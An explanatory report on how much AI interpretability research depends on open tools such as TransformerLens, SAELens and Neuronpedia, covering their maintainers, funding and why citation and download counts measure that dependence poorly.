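# How far alignment research depends on open community tools, and how well this can be measured

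## The tools in question and the meaning of dependence

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend. One branch, mechanistic interpretability, tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal computations. Much of the published work in this branch uses software that independent or grant-funded researchers wrote, such as the libraries TransformerLens and SAELens and the website Neuronpedia. These are open tools, meaning software, or hosted services with public code, that any researcher may use free of charge.

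It is hard to establish how far alignment research depends on such tools, because the evidence is mostly counts (citations, downloads, code repositories that list a tool) and people mean several different things by "depends". Most of the evidence also concerns interpretability, so it supports few conclusions about alignment research that doesn't study model internals.

### What a researcher does to a model

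A transformer, the usual kind of language model, splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers, a vector. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the rest as a stream of vectors to which every layer of the network adds something. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feedforward part, which works on one token at a time:

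x_mid = x + Attention(x and the vectors of earlier tokens)

x_new = x_mid + Feedforward(x_mid)

After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. The numbers the model computes along the way are called activations. They change with each text, while the weights stay fixed after training.

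A researcher who wants to know how the model arrived at a score has to load the model, record activations, change some of them and compare the outputs. Changing activations matters because an activation can correlate with an answer without helping to produce it.

Researchers often practice on GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, because it runs on a laptop. Suppose a researcher wants to find where in the network the model computes which city a landmark is in. With TransformerLens, one line of code loads the model by name and another runs it on a text such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". The run returns the logits and a cache, which is a table of activations, each stored under the name of the place in the network where it arose. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) gives the example blocks.0.hook_in, the name for the vector that enters the first layer. The researcher then runs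 "The Colosseum is in the city of" and keeps that cache too.

To alter an activation, the researcher writes a function of a few lines that takes one vector and returns another, in this case the last-token vector from the Colosseum run. The researcher attaches the function to a named place in the model, and the library calls it there during the next Eiffel Tower run, so that all later layers use the substituted vector. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Paris" leads "Rome" by 4 points in the unmodified run. If a swap at the second layer changes nothing and a swap at the ninth leaves "Paris" 1 point behind, then information about the city reached the last token somewhere between those two layers.

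Researchers can do all of this without TransformerLens, because PyTorch, the general-purpose library it is built on, can also attach functions to parts of a network. TransformerLens adds a ready-made cache and gives the same parts the same names in different models, so code for one model also works on others.

### Five tools and their connections

Raw activations are hard to read. GPT-2 small has 768 numbers per token in its main stream, and single neurons tend to respond to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that researchers train to rewrite this activity as a few active features that people may be able to interpret. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, give the general form. From an activation vector h the network computes

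z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

and then rebuilds h as W_dec z + b_dec. Each entry of z is a feature, and f keeps the entries from falling below zero. The vector z is much longer than h, often 32 times or more, but training pushes most of its entries to zero while keeping the rebuilt h close to the original. To guess what a feature stands for, a researcher collects the texts on which it is strongest.

A feature circuit is a graph of which features caused which others, and which of them caused the model's answer. Hanna and colleagues divide the work into training the SAEs or similar networks, finding the circuit, drawing and labelling it, and changing features to check the interpretation. The table shows where each tool is used. The makers and dates for SAELens and NNsight are the ones Hanna and colleagues cite.

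| Tool | What it does | Makers and date |
|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | Loads models, records and changes activations | Neel Nanda, 2022 |
| NNsight | Gives the same kind of access to a model's internals | Jaden Fiotto-Kaufman, David Bau and colleagues, paper of 2025 |
| SAELens | Trains sparse autoencoders | Joseph Bloom, Curt Tigges, Anthony Duong and David Chanin, 2024 |
| Neuronpedia | Displays features in a web browser and lets users search and change them | Johnny Lin, 2023 |
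| circuit-tracer | Finds, draws and tests feature circuits | Michael Hanna, Mateusz Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025 |

Nanda writes in the TransformerLens documentation that he built the tool after leaving Anthropic's interpretability team. Working independently, he found plenty of free software for using and training models but very little for studying their internals. He based much of the design on Garcon, a tool that Nelson Elhage and Chris Olah had built at Anthropic. Anthropic's researchers therefore already had a substitute when TransformerLens appeared. By Nanda's account, outsiders had nothing as good, so an estimate of dependence for one group will not apply to the other.

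Version 2.0 of TransformerLens dropped a component for inserting SAEs into a model, and Meyer's *TransformerLens 2.0* directed users to the newer SAELens instead. Joseph Bloom has contributed to several of these projects. He is listed with Nanda as an author in the citation for TransformerLens, co-created SAELens, and helped redirect Neuronpedia.

Neuronpedia began in the summer of 2023 as a reference work on the neurons of GPT-2 small, as Lin (2025) recounts in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*. Lin first built a game in which the public wrote explanations of neurons. It brought in more than 10,000 explanations but served only one narrow research question, and in early 2024, at Bloom's direction, he dropped it to support researchers more broadly. He released the code on 31 March 2025. Before then, Neuronpedia was free to use but not an open tool in the strict sense, so anyone who counts the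 use of open tools has to decide how to treat that earlier period.

circuit-tracer sits on top of the others. With its default settings, a model in circuit-tracer is a TransformerLens model with additions. Users can switch to NNsight, which covers every language model on the HuggingFace model-sharing site, though Hanna and colleagues describe that option as slower and experimental. Someone who installs circuit-tracer and keeps the defaults therefore runs TransformerLens, perhaps without ever having learned it. Neuronpedia offers the same circuit-finding in a browser, with no code to write.

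Circuit-tracer also came from within the companies. Anthropic developed the method, and its *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) credits the library to Hanna and Piotrowski, two participants in the company's fellowship programme, with two mentors. It credits the Neuronpedia part to Decode Research, the group around Lin and Tigges.

An experiment that Hanna and colleagues repeated on Gemma-2 (2B), an open model from Google, shows most clearly what the combination makes possible. Anthropic had found that when its models are asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they reach the answer through an internal step, "Texas". The circuit for Gemma-2 also contained Texas features. The team multiplied these by −4 and raised the features for California to ten times their value. The probability of "Austin" fell from 0.44 to 0.09, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer, at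 0.30. An outsider could thus use a public model to check a kind of finding that had come from inside a company.

### Who maintains TransformerLens, and with what money

Nanda handed over the library long ago. Bryce Meyer, a software engineer with no research background, became its main maintainer in April 2024 after Bloom asked him, working part-time at first. (Meyer gives the month but not the year, but he describes adding support for Llama 3, which Meta published in April 2024.) In his first month, he and other contributors merged about 30 pending changes from around 20 people. Jonah Larson, who had worked with Meyer in an earlier job, took over in February 2026 and released version 3.0 in April.

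Contributors used to rewrite each new family of models inside TransformerLens, which was slow and introduced errors. Larson calls this the library's biggest pain point. Version 3.0 wraps the HuggingFace implementation instead and covers 48 architectures, while version 2.0 covered roughly two dozen families.

Manifund's *TransformerLens Bridge Funding*, a page on a site where donors publicly fund projects, records part of the money for this change. Meyer asked for $10,000 for two months of his own work and $3,000 for Fabian, a contributor he was mentoring. The full goal was $30,000, which he estimated would let him manage the library through the rest of 2025. Secondary listings wrongly present this goal as a grant. Nanda wrote that he had suggested the application and funded two months of the work. He declared a conflict of interest because he had created the library and some of his own projects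 would benefit, though he had no financial stake. Another donor, Austin Chen, added a small sum. Meyer later reported that full-time development was funded until the end of the year, without naming an amount or a source.

Secondary listings also show two grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on catastrophic risks, in April 2023 and April 2024. It is doubtful that the April 2023 grant went to Meyer. The fund's own report on its grants up to the end of that month, *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), does not name him among the April recipients, and he says he became seriously involved in AI safety only some months later. However, he could be one of the 52 grantees who asked to be left off the public list. A grant in April 2024 would fit the date of Meyer's appointment, but the fund's report does not cover that period, and the grant's recipient and amount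 remain unconfirmed.

Bergal and colleagues list a $50,000 grant to Bloom in February 2023 for research on decision transformers, which are related to language models. The TransformerLens documentation includes his decision-transformer code as an example of the library in use, so the money went to a user of the library, not to its upkeep. The fund is now closing, and a successor is due to replace it, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*.

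On these figures, the main maintainer's time cost about $5,000 a month. How much the library matters and whether it is a bargain both depend on what the research would have lost without it, which we can't infer from the low price.

### Four meanings of "relied on"

A claim that research relied on a tool can mean any of four things. The weakest is exposure, which means that a person was taught or shown the tool, whether or not they later used it in research. Use means that a project ran the tool at some point. Dependence means that without the tool, the project would have been worse, slower or more expensive, or would not have happened. Counterfactual contribution is the difference between the research that happened and what would have happened without the tool.

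A researcher can be exposed to a tool without using it for a paper. For example, someone writing about how a small language model adds two-digit numbers might have learned TransformerLens in ARENA, a training programme whose interpretability exercises use the library, but then run all her experiments in NNsight.

Now suppose she did run TransformerLens, but only for one figure, which she cut before publication. The project used the tool but did not meaningfully depend on it, because the paper would have been just as good, and finished almost as quickly, without it.

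Suppose instead that the author ran the main experiments in TransformerLens, and that the project took three months instead of the five it would have taken with her own code. (These durations are invented.) The project depended on the tool, which saved it two months. But a second team, working with its own code, was going to publish the same result after four months, so without TransformerLens the field would have had the result only one month later. If the second team had also needed only three months, the tool's counterfactual contribution to this result would have been zero, though the author would still have been right to say that her project depended on it.

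Real cases are more complicated than this example. Exposure applies to a person, use and dependence to a project, and counterfactual contribution to a whole body of research, so a figure for one cannot be converted into a figure for another. The four also don't always occur in order. The circuit-tracer user who keeps the default settings, for example, uses TransformerLens without any exposure to it.

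"Without the tool" is also ambiguous. It can mean that one author lacks the library while everything else stays the same, in which case she uses the best available substitute. It can also mean that Nanda never wrote the library in 2022, in which case somebody else might have written a similar one, or fewer people might have entered the field. Nanda says he wanted to make it easier to get into interpretability from outside the large companies. If he succeeded, part of the library's contribution lies in projects whose authors would otherwise be working on something else, and asking researchers how much time the library saved on each project will miss that part.

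### Indicators and what they indicate

Nobody can observe the research that would have happened without TransformerLens, so people rely on indicators, which are observable signs that they take to reflect something hidden. Measurement theory calls the hidden thing the construct. For example, an exam mark is an indicator of a construct, what the pupil knows. The mark is useful as long as it rises and falls with the pupil's knowledge. Whether it does has to be tested with evidence, and the relationship can fail in particular cases.

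Sheikh Abdur Raheem Ali made an argument of this kind in support of Meyer's request on Manifund. He noted that over 500 public repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub relied on the TransformerLens package, including repositories from Redwood Research and Apollo Research, two AI safety organisations. If the count comes from GitHub's record of which repositories list the package as required, "relied on" is an interpretation, because a folder of course exercises can list the package just as a year-long research project can. The figure makes it very likely that many people have tried the library, but it is much weaker evidence that their research would have suffered without it.

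Callum McDougall's comment on the same page is more directly about dependence. He wrote that TransformerLens had been invaluable to the creation of ARENA. He was well placed to judge this because he wrote ARENA's interpretability tutorials, but his comment is one person's judgement about teaching material, made in support of a funding request.

The TransformerLens documentation has a gallery of eight pieces of research "involving" the library, which means only that they used it. Nanda, who wrote the library, is an author of five of them. He could write the software he needed, so those five would probably still exist if he had never released it, though the research might have been slower. The other three are better places to look for the effect of the library being public, because they were done by people who did not have to build the tool first.

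Hanna and colleagues note that many libraries exist for training sparse autoencoders and that research using sparse autoencoders is common. When they wrote, only one library supported the later steps of finding and testing circuits, and there was little research of that kind. They conclude that technical difficulty and incompatible tools had held it back. The pattern is consistent with their conclusion, and they have first-hand experience of the difficulty. But people also write libraries for work that many others already want to do, so interest in sparse autoencoders may have come before the libraries.

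## Three views of what the usage figures show

Few people doubt that TransformerLens, SAELens and Neuronpedia have many users, but people can disagree about how much later research depended on these tools. One view is that wide adoption shows much of it did. Another is that the usage figures miss most of the reliance, because researchers use infrastructure without naming it. A third is that the figures overstate the reliance, because people use many things they don't need and tool makers may try to raise whatever number their funders look at.

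Only the first of these conclusions comes from writing about interpretability tools. The other two come from research on scientific software in general, so they may not fully apply to a young field in which many researchers publish their code.

### Wide use as a sign of success

In 2026 Manifund reviewed its early regrants, which are grants made by individuals from budgets it gives them. Two of them, from July 2023, gave $2,500 to Neuronpedia and $25,000 to Joseph Bloom. By Manifund's account, the $2,500 was Neuronpedia's first funding, and the $25,000 paid for six months of Bloom's research. Bloom and Neuronpedia then collaborated on tools that are "widely used in mechanistic interpretability". Bloom released SAELens and worked with Google DeepMind on Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma models. Neuronpedia later raised money from four other funders,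 and DeepMind and Anthropic use it as infrastructure.

Manifund offers this as evidence that two small grants succeeded. It does not say that particular research would have failed without the tools, though a reader could easily get that impression.

One can reasonably argue that researchers rely on the tools they use. Interpretability researchers can program, and PyTorch already lets them do most of what TransformerLens does. Adopting someone else's library takes time and leaves a project dependent on other people to fix bugs, so researchers who keep using it presumably get benefits that outweigh these drawbacks. Afiaz, Ivanov and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Software Impact Designed for Biomedical Research*, argue similarly that a download of medical software shows only that somebody tried to get the tool, while repeated use by the same people suggests that they find it useful.

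On this argument, use by DeepMind and Anthropic is good evidence of the tool's quality, because both companies have engineers who could build a replacement. That ability also means they would lose less if the tool disappeared, so their use is weak evidence of dependence.

Manifund's account is also part of an appeal for at least $2 million, and preferably $5 million, for its 2026 regranting programme. Manifund asked an AI system, Claude, to rank its past grants, then presented the first five and the eighth as its "top hits". It is open about this and points readers to the full list of grants. It argues that a few large successes can justify a whole programme, which requires only that the best cases be real. But a funder can't work out from six chosen successes how often a grant to a tool maker leads to a widely used tool.

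Bloom's grant also has a less direct history than the summary suggests. In a progress report posted on Manifund during the grant, Bloom explained that the money was for studying trajectory models, which learn to act from records of past behaviour. The work went more slowly than he had expected, and he wrote that he couldn't claim it had done much for alignment or interpretability. His two main funders agreed to his request to switch to sparse autoencoders. He then wrote his own library for training these models, under Nanda's supervision at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. By then he also had a grant from another funder, LightSpeed, for a further six months.

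The Manifund grant looked good in 2026 because of SAELens, which it was not meant to fund. Manifund's funders can fairly take credit for choosing Bloom and letting him change course. But LightSpeed could also claim SAELens as a success, and so, less directly, could the Long-Term Future Fund, which had paid for his earlier research. Similarly, the $2,500 for Neuronpedia went to a project then centered on the game that Lin later dropped.

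Nanda's argument for TransformerLens is about people entering the field. He knew what outsiders lacked because he had co-written *Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which describes Anthropic's internal tool. He writes in the TransformerLens documentation that the open tools left him "extremely frustrated". By February 2023, when Daniel Filan interviewed him for the podcast AXRP (2023), he was doing independent research and producing resources to help build the field.

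His motive was partly his own convenience. According to an older version of the TransformerLens documentation, his main design principle was to minimize the time between having an idea for an experiment and seeing the result. He wanted research to feel like play, and hoped that what made his own work easier would also help others.

He argues that the effect is wider. Interpretability has many important open problems that a researcher can work on with a small model in an online notebook, and when one remains unsolved, the usual reason is that the field has too few people. If a free library brings more people in, then in his view it deserves some credit for everything they go on to publish, including papers for which they used different software.

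This is the strongest version of the claim that later work depended on the tools, because it doesn't require any one project to have needed the library. But the usage figures support only part of it. They show that people took up TransformerLens, not that those people would have stayed out of the field without it. Nanda was also publishing a starter guide, a list of 200 open problems, a glossary and video lectures, and a newcomer who used all of them can't easily tell which one brought them in. The shortage of people may also have eased. Manifund says the number of AI safety researchers and projects is growing massively in 2026, and that the difficulty will be directing money to the right ones.

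### Reliance that nobody records

The argument that usage figures miss most reliance draws on a 2011 study by Howison and Herbsleb, summarised in *The Reciprocal Impact of Science and Software* (Mockus, 2026). Howison and Herbsleb took one paper each from physics, structural biology and microbiology, and traced by hand the chains of software behind them, with the help of 28 interviews. Some of the essential software never appeared in anyone's citations, including SBGrid, a software distribution that served more than 140 laboratories, and ROOT4STAR, an analysis library.

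Howison and Herbsleb attribute this to academic incentives. Researchers earn a reputation by publishing on topics in their own field, not by using or maintaining software. An author therefore gains little by listing every program that a result depends on, and someone who spends a year repairing a shared library gets little credit for it. They also expect these incentives to produce too many separate packages and too few collaborative ones. A likely reason is that a new package can be the subject of a paper, while a repair to someone else's package usually can't.

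Howison and Herbsleb's account would predict the many separate, incompatible tools that Hanna and colleagues complained of in interpretability, although several teams starting work at once could produce the same result.

The requested citation for TransformerLens is another example. It names Nanda and Bloom but not the maintainers, Meyer and Larson. Even if every user included it, the people who have kept the library working since 2024 would get no credit from citations. A funder who looked only at citations could see that the library matters but couldn't tell whose work to pay for.

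Papers may also leave out the software that their tools depend on. Someone who uses circuit-tracer may mention it but not TransformerLens or PyTorch, which it depends on. In his progress report, Bloom writes that he built his training library on "a few open-source libraries" but doesn't name them. He had no reason to, since he was writing for funders, but anyone trying to reconstruct what SAELens depended on would have to look at the code.

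Mockus tries to find such hidden layers on a large scale. He links a nearly complete copy of the world's public code to two databases of scientific papers, then ranks software by how many other projects need it. The packages that stand out include PyTorch, which belongs to a group of machine-learning and data-analysis tools he calls largely invisible. The argument from unnamed reliance is therefore hard to use for TransformerLens alone, because it applies equally to PyTorch and the software PyTorch depends on. Compared with those, TransformerLens may be one of the more visible parts of an interpretability project.

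A study of biomedical software by Brown and colleagues (2024), which Mockus also describes, found large gaps between how often papers mention a package and how central it is in the network of packages that need one another. The package isoband had no mentions at all and ranked in roughly the top 1% for centrality. But the gap also ran the other way: GSVA and MAST, with 2,000 to 3,000 mentions each, were below the median. A lack of mentions can therefore hide an important package, and a large number of mentions can belong to a package on which little other software rests. (Centrality isn't a measure of contribution either. A package can be at the centre of the network and still be easy to replace.)

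These examples do not easily support the claim that the figures miss *most* reliance. Mockus wanted to rank software by the papers that name it, but the links between papers and software were too sparse. They recovered none of the 65 suitable cases that people had checked by hand. He used dependents instead, which he says are a stand-in for what he wanted to measure.

He also found that the correlation between reuse and citations depended on how he matched repositories to papers. Matching through papers that name a repository gave 137 cases and a correlation of 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Matching through the papers that repositories list for themselves gave 1,067 cases and a weak positive correlation of 0.13. He declines to conclude that reuse and citation are unrelated. If the matching rule changes the answer for a large part of science, a single figure for hidden reliance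 on interpretability tools deserves a lot of suspicion.

Somebody who believes that researchers rely on tools without naming them can count every paper that names no tools as a further example, even if no tools were used. To avoid this mistake, they need another record of use, such as the project's code or an interview with its authors. Howison and Herbsleb had such a record for the three papers they studied, which is why their study is persuasive despite its small size.

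### Counts as partial signals

The case for caution comes from the "responsible metrics" movement, whose supporters want numbers to inform expert judgement without replacing it. In *Measuring What Matters in the Age of AI*, Malviya-Thakur, Milewicz and colleagues (2026) apply this view to research software. They reviewed 49 works on the subject and concluded that many popular metrics are partial signals and, on their own, weak measures of scientific impact.

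Their main complaint is that people confuse an indicator with what it is supposed to indicate. A star on GitHub, a kind of public bookmark, shows that somebody noticed a project. A download shows that a person or machine obtained a copy. Automated tests download a package each time they run, and installing one package often brings in many others. They give the example of a package downloaded a million times because other packages need it. That figure is little help in judging whether the package advanced any particular research. A citation shows scholarly recognition but doesn't capture the value of maintenance.

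Malviya-Thakur and colleagues also describe how usage figures can be too low, because some disciplines rarely cite software, and mentoring, support and code review mostly go uncounted. They do not say that tools contribute less than their figures suggest. Overstatement occurs when someone treats the number of users as a measure of how much research a tool has advanced, even if every user is genuine and nobody has tried to influence the count.

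Afiaz and colleagues show why people make this step anyway. They surveyed 48 people involved in software projects under a US cancer-research programme, and 54% said that evaluating their software's impact had helped to justify funding. The things they wanted to measure but couldn't included what users do with the results, which is close to what a funder most wants to know. Usage numbers are easier to get, so applicants cite those.

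The same team inspected 44 tools and counted the papers that described using each one. A tool's age accounted for more of the variation than anything else they examined. Tools with fuller documentation, a Twitter presence or visible signs of testing also had more papers, but once the team allowed for age, only extensive channels for user feedback still had a statistically significant association. Age would also distort a comparison between TransformerLens, from 2022, and circuit-tracer, from 2025, because the older library has had three more years to gain users, regardless of how useful each is to a project today. Afiaz and colleagues add that a tool with few users can still matter a great deal to its field.

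Usage figures may also become less reliable once money depends on them. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Malviya-Thakur and colleagues describe it as rewarding the desired action without rewarding the desired outcome.

Usage figures can mislead even when nobody cheats. Suppose that a maintainer has one free month before she applies for a new grant (all the numbers here are invented). She could fix a memory fault that is delaying each of ten research teams by a week, or she could write course notebooks that will lead 60 students to publish repositories listing her library. The repair would save ten weeks of research but add no dependents, while the notebooks would raise the number of dependents from 200 to 260. If her funder looks at dependents, the notebooks would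 help her application more. They may do some good by bringing people into the field, but the funder would be wrong to read the 30% rise in dependents as a 30% rise in researchers' reliance on the library.

If an early endorsement helps a project attract later donors, their money is partly a result of the endorsement and can't serve as an independent check on it. This could happen in the funding of interpretability tools. Ali supported Meyer's funding request by citing the number of repositories that use TransformerLens. When Manifund announced its 2025 programme, it wrote that its public grant write-ups give recipients "social proof" that helps them raise money later, and that early comments from two of its grantmakers had probably helped Timaeus, an AI safety research group, to do so. In its 2026 look back, Manifund valued its $143,000 in grants to Timaeus at $7.6 million by treating them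 like an investor's stake and basing the figure on the money Timaeus raised afterwards. It also mentions Neuronpedia's later donors as a sign of success.

There is no good evidence that the makers of these tools have pursued higher usage figures for their own sake. Lin did the opposite with Neuronpedia, giving up the game even though its count of public explanations would have looked good in any application. Malviya-Thakur and colleagues expect AI systems to make it easier to inflate activity on a project, but they describe this as a risk they anticipate, not one they have observed.

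They advise funders to ask applicants which metrics they will use and how they will interpret them, and not to rely on promises of stars or downloads. In their example, the developer of a simulation library argues for continued support by presenting citations, mentions in papers, a count of outside reuse, three named groups that use the library and a short account of a case in which it mattered. By this standard, the comments on Meyer's request were better than a bare count of repositories because they also named particular users. But no comments came from people who had no stake in the answer, or who had tried the library and found that they could do without it.

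The review is fairly modest evidence. It began from works its authors already knew, and did not measure how far different readers would agree on the classification. Mockus is also one of its authors, so the same researcher argues both that software's role in science goes largely unrecorded and that usage counts measure it poorly.

These two positions are compatible, because a count of mentions can be both too low as a measure of use and too high as a measure of dependence. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that out of 100 research projects, 60 ran a tool, 30 named it in their papers, and 10 would have been noticeably worse without it. The 30 mentions would then be half the number of projects that used the tool and three times the number that depended on it.

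### Four questions that divide the views

The first disagreement is about what citations show. If researchers mostly cite the tools their results depend on, a long list of papers citing a tool is good evidence that later work depended on it. Howison and Herbsleb would expect many projects that used the tool to be missing from the list. Malviya-Thakur and colleagues would expect the list to include both projects that needed the tool and projects that cited it out of courtesy or habit. Comparing papers with their published code would test whether projects are missing. Testing whether the citing projects needed the tool requires reading what each paper says it did with it.

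Counts taken from code don't depend on authors remembering to cite the library, but they include coursework and abandoned trials, and leave out people who use the library through another package. Such a count may be too high or too low as a measure of research use, depending on which of these groups is larger. Stars can't be used to tell which, because they are only loosely related to reuse.

Training matters most to Nanda's argument. ARENA's interpretability tutorials include TransformerLens code to copy, so anyone who works through them has almost certainly used the library. Afiaz and colleagues warn that a class or workshop can produce a spike in usage. On that reading, a new group of students raises the count without adding to research. Nanda's argument holds only if some of those students go on to do interpretability research that they would not have done if learning it had been harder.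 To check this, someone would have to follow the students after the course and find out what else could have brought them into the field.

The last question is what would have happened without the open tools, and people who agree on every usage figure could still disagree about it. Bloom, for example, might have spent a few extra weeks writing the missing parts himself if the open libraries he built on had not existed. Or he might have decided it was too much work and stayed with trajectory models, in which case SAELens would not have come from him.

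## What citations and mentions in papers record

Suppose a research team uses TransformerLens for a project. Five things have to happen before that project adds one to the library's citation count, and projects can be missed or wrongly counted at each step.

1. The team has to publish a paper. Abandoned projects leave no citations. Neither, usually, do blog posts, where a fair amount of interpretability research appears, because citation indexes mostly skip them.
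2. The authors have to put an entry in the reference list. They may only name the library in the text, or leave it out altogether. Conversely, authors who never ran it may cite it in a survey of related tools.
3. The entry has to point to the library. Authors may instead cite the tutorial that taught them to use it, or an earlier paper that used it.
4. A citation index, such as Google Scholar or Semantic Scholar, has to match the entry to a record of the cited work. It may drop an entry that matches nothing, or create several records for one tool.
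5. Somebody has to find all the records, add up the citing papers and remove duplicates.

Citations of TransformerLens are particularly hard to match because it has no paper of its own. The citation requested in its README, the introductory page of its code repository, is a web entry with a title, two authors (Nanda and Bloom), a year and a GitHub address. An older copy of the README lists Nanda as the only author and gives an address under his personal account. Researchers who followed the two versions would therefore have written different entries, neither with the permanent identifier that indexes use to match papers.

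Published reference lists cite tools inconsistently. *InTraVisTo* (2025), a paper about a visualisation tool, appears to list TransformerLens twice, once dated 2021, before the library existed, and once dated 2022. *MURANO* (2026), which presents software for running interpretability experiments, credits SAELens to four authors, while *Interpreto* (2025) credits it to Bloom and Chanin alone. The address of SAELens has also changed. *MURANO* gives one under Decode Research, while the TransformerLens README still links to one under Bloom's name. NNsight has a preprint from 2024, but Hanna and colleagues cite a paper from 2025, so a citation index has to merge the two.

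Some papers cite a tool only to describe the field. *Interpreto* presents its own explainability library and names TransformerLens, NNsight, Neuronpedia and SAELens in an appendix on related libraries. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review article, cites TransformerLens as a key practical tool while explaining how researchers run experiments. These citations show that the authors know the tools and think them worth mentioning, but neither passage reports an experiment that used them.

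One web search found no published citation count for TransformerLens that gave a date and named the index used. It is unclear whether anyone has published such counts for SAELens or NNsight. Anyone can look up a current count in an index, but it would be hard to interpret without knowing what share of users cite the tool and what share of those citations the index includes. Researchers have measured both shares, but only in other fields.

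### How often authors cite the software they name

The best-known measurement comes from *Software in the scientific literature* (2015), for which Howison and Bullard looked for every mention of software in a random sample of 90 biology articles. The articles were published between 2000 and 2010 in journals from three tiers of impact factor. According to Mockus's summary, only 65% of the articles mentioned any software, and together they contained 286 mentions.

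Howison and Bullard's abstract gives the share of software mentions with a formal citation as between 31% and 43%, but other summaries give 39% or 44%. The underlying counts, reprinted in *Don't mention it* (Druskat, Chue Hong and colleagues, 2024), explain most of the disagreement. Of 286 mentions, 105 cited a publication, 6 a user manual, and 15 a project's name or website. Counting all three as formal citations gives 44%, and leaving out the names and websites gives 39%. Another 90 mentions gave only the software's name, and 53 followed the style used for laboratory instruments, with the maker and sometimes an address in brackets.

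Software packages seem to be cited more often when they request it. Du, Cohoon and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding progress in software citation*, report that 18% of the packages in Howison and Bullard's sample had a citation request, and that 68% of the mentions of packages with a request followed it. TransformerLens has a request, so if the pattern in biology holds for alignment research, its users should cite it more often than the average package. This comparison is loose, because packages that request citations probably differ from the others in other ways too. Many are likely to be academic projects, whose users also want citations and know their value.

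The 68% is also a share of mentions, so it leaves out every paper whose authors used a package without naming it. The 35% of articles with no mention may include many such papers or hardly any, and there is no way to tell from the articles alone.

Later estimates are lower than Howison and Bullard's 44%. *A multi-level analysis of data quality for formal software citation* (Schindler, Hossain and colleagues, 2023) lists three, of 16%, 18% and about 25%. These come mostly from biomedical articles, and some rely on software that extracts mentions automatically, whereas Howison and Bullard worked by hand. The amount of software mentioned also varies greatly by field, from 0.2 items per article in one economics study to 30.8 in one bioinformatics study.

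The rates vary so much within the life sciences that there is no good reason to apply any of them to interpretability. There is no data on whether interpretability researchers cite tools more or less often than life scientists do. They might plausibly cite them more, since they write code themselves and can paste a ready-made entry from a README into their reference list, or less, if they think of a library as part of the programming environment, like PyTorch.

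### What an index does with the reference

Schindler and colleagues traced references from articles to the index, starting with a hand-checked collection of software mentions from PLoS journals and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical papers. Of the references attached to these mentions, 70% pointed to an article about the software and 22% to the software itself. Citation guidelines recommend citing the software itself, because an article about it doesn't show which version someone ran.

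The team then looked up the same references in two large databases in August 2022. Semantic Scholar lacked 36 of 157 direct citations of software (23%), even though it held the citing articles, but only 4 of 382 citations of software articles (1%). The gap was smaller in Crossref, whose data come from publishers. It lacked 8 of 155 direct citations and 1 of 381 citations of software articles.

Even when Semantic Scholar kept a reference, it often recorded it incorrectly. About a quarter of the software and manual citations had duplicate entries, and in 16% of the direct citations the database had added wrong information. One article cited the molecular viewer DS Viewer Pro, with its maker and version. Semantic Scholar's entry has a title and a year, but no authors and no identifier for the cited work, so the citation can't be counted toward any record of the software.

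These missing references can distort comparisons between tools. People who follow TransformerLens's request cite the software itself, the kind of reference that Semantic Scholar lost most often, while people who cite NNsight can cite a paper. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 papers cite each tool. At the rates Schindler and colleagues found, Semantic Scholar would contain about 77 of the references to TransformerLens and 99 of those to NNsight, and a funder who compared the two would wrongly conclude that NNsight had more users. The exact loss today is unknown, because the rates are four years old and come from journals, while interpretability researchers publish mostly preprints and conference papers. The rates are therefore more reliable evidence of which tool is undercounted than of how large the undercount is.

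A paper about the software doesn't solve everything, though, as lme4 shows. It is a package for the programming language R that fits linear mixed-effects models, a kind of statistical model for grouped data. Li, Chen and Yan (2018), in *Challenges of measuring the impact of software*, chose it because researchers mention it more than almost any other R package, its developers and others have published several papers about it, and its odd name is easy to search for. They looked for everything a user might cite to credit the package.

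According to Mockus's summary, they found more than ten such objects, which authors cited in over 100 different forms. Counting the citations of one object captured only about half of the total. For one of the objects, a dedicated index of software citations had only about 6% of the true count.

One of those objects, the lme4 paper, is now among the most cited papers of the century. Douglas Bates, one of its authors, reports in *Citations of our lme4 paper* (Bates, 2025) that it had a median rank of 14 in a list compiled by *Nature*. *Nature* used a median because databases gave different citation counts, so there is no single agreed count even for an ordinary journal article with tens of thousands of readers.

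TransformerLens can be cited in several ways, though fewer than lme4. A user who wants to credit the library might follow either of the two versions of its citation request, or might instead cite the documentation site, Nanda's explainer or the ARENA tutorials. Anyone who counts citations of the library has to decide whether to include these other sources. Including the tutorials would capture more of the library's users, but also people who read the tutorials and then used a different tool.

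### Searching the text instead

Searching papers for a tool's name finds those that mention it without citing it. TransformerLens has a distinctive enough name for this, although its README spells it three ways: "TransformerLens", "transformer_lens" and "transformer lens". circuit-tracer is harder to search for, because "circuit tracing" is also what people call the method. Afiaz and colleagues had the same problem with DANA, a tool for analysing small RNA molecules, which shares its name with several unrelated methods.

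People use automated tools to find mentions of software in large collections of papers. Druskat and colleagues checked samples from two of the resulting datasets by hand, one built from 77,000 papers connected with COVID-19 and the other from about 20 million mostly biomedical papers. In the COVID-19 set, 69 of 150 sampled mentions (46%) were not mentions of software. (The 54% in their abstract is the share that were.) In the larger set, 23 of 100 were not.

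The larger dataset also includes automatic links from mentions to code repositories. A researcher would need these links to count the users of a particular tool. Of 55 sampled mentions with a single link, 36 led to the wrong software. In nine of these, the search had found a different program with exactly the same name.

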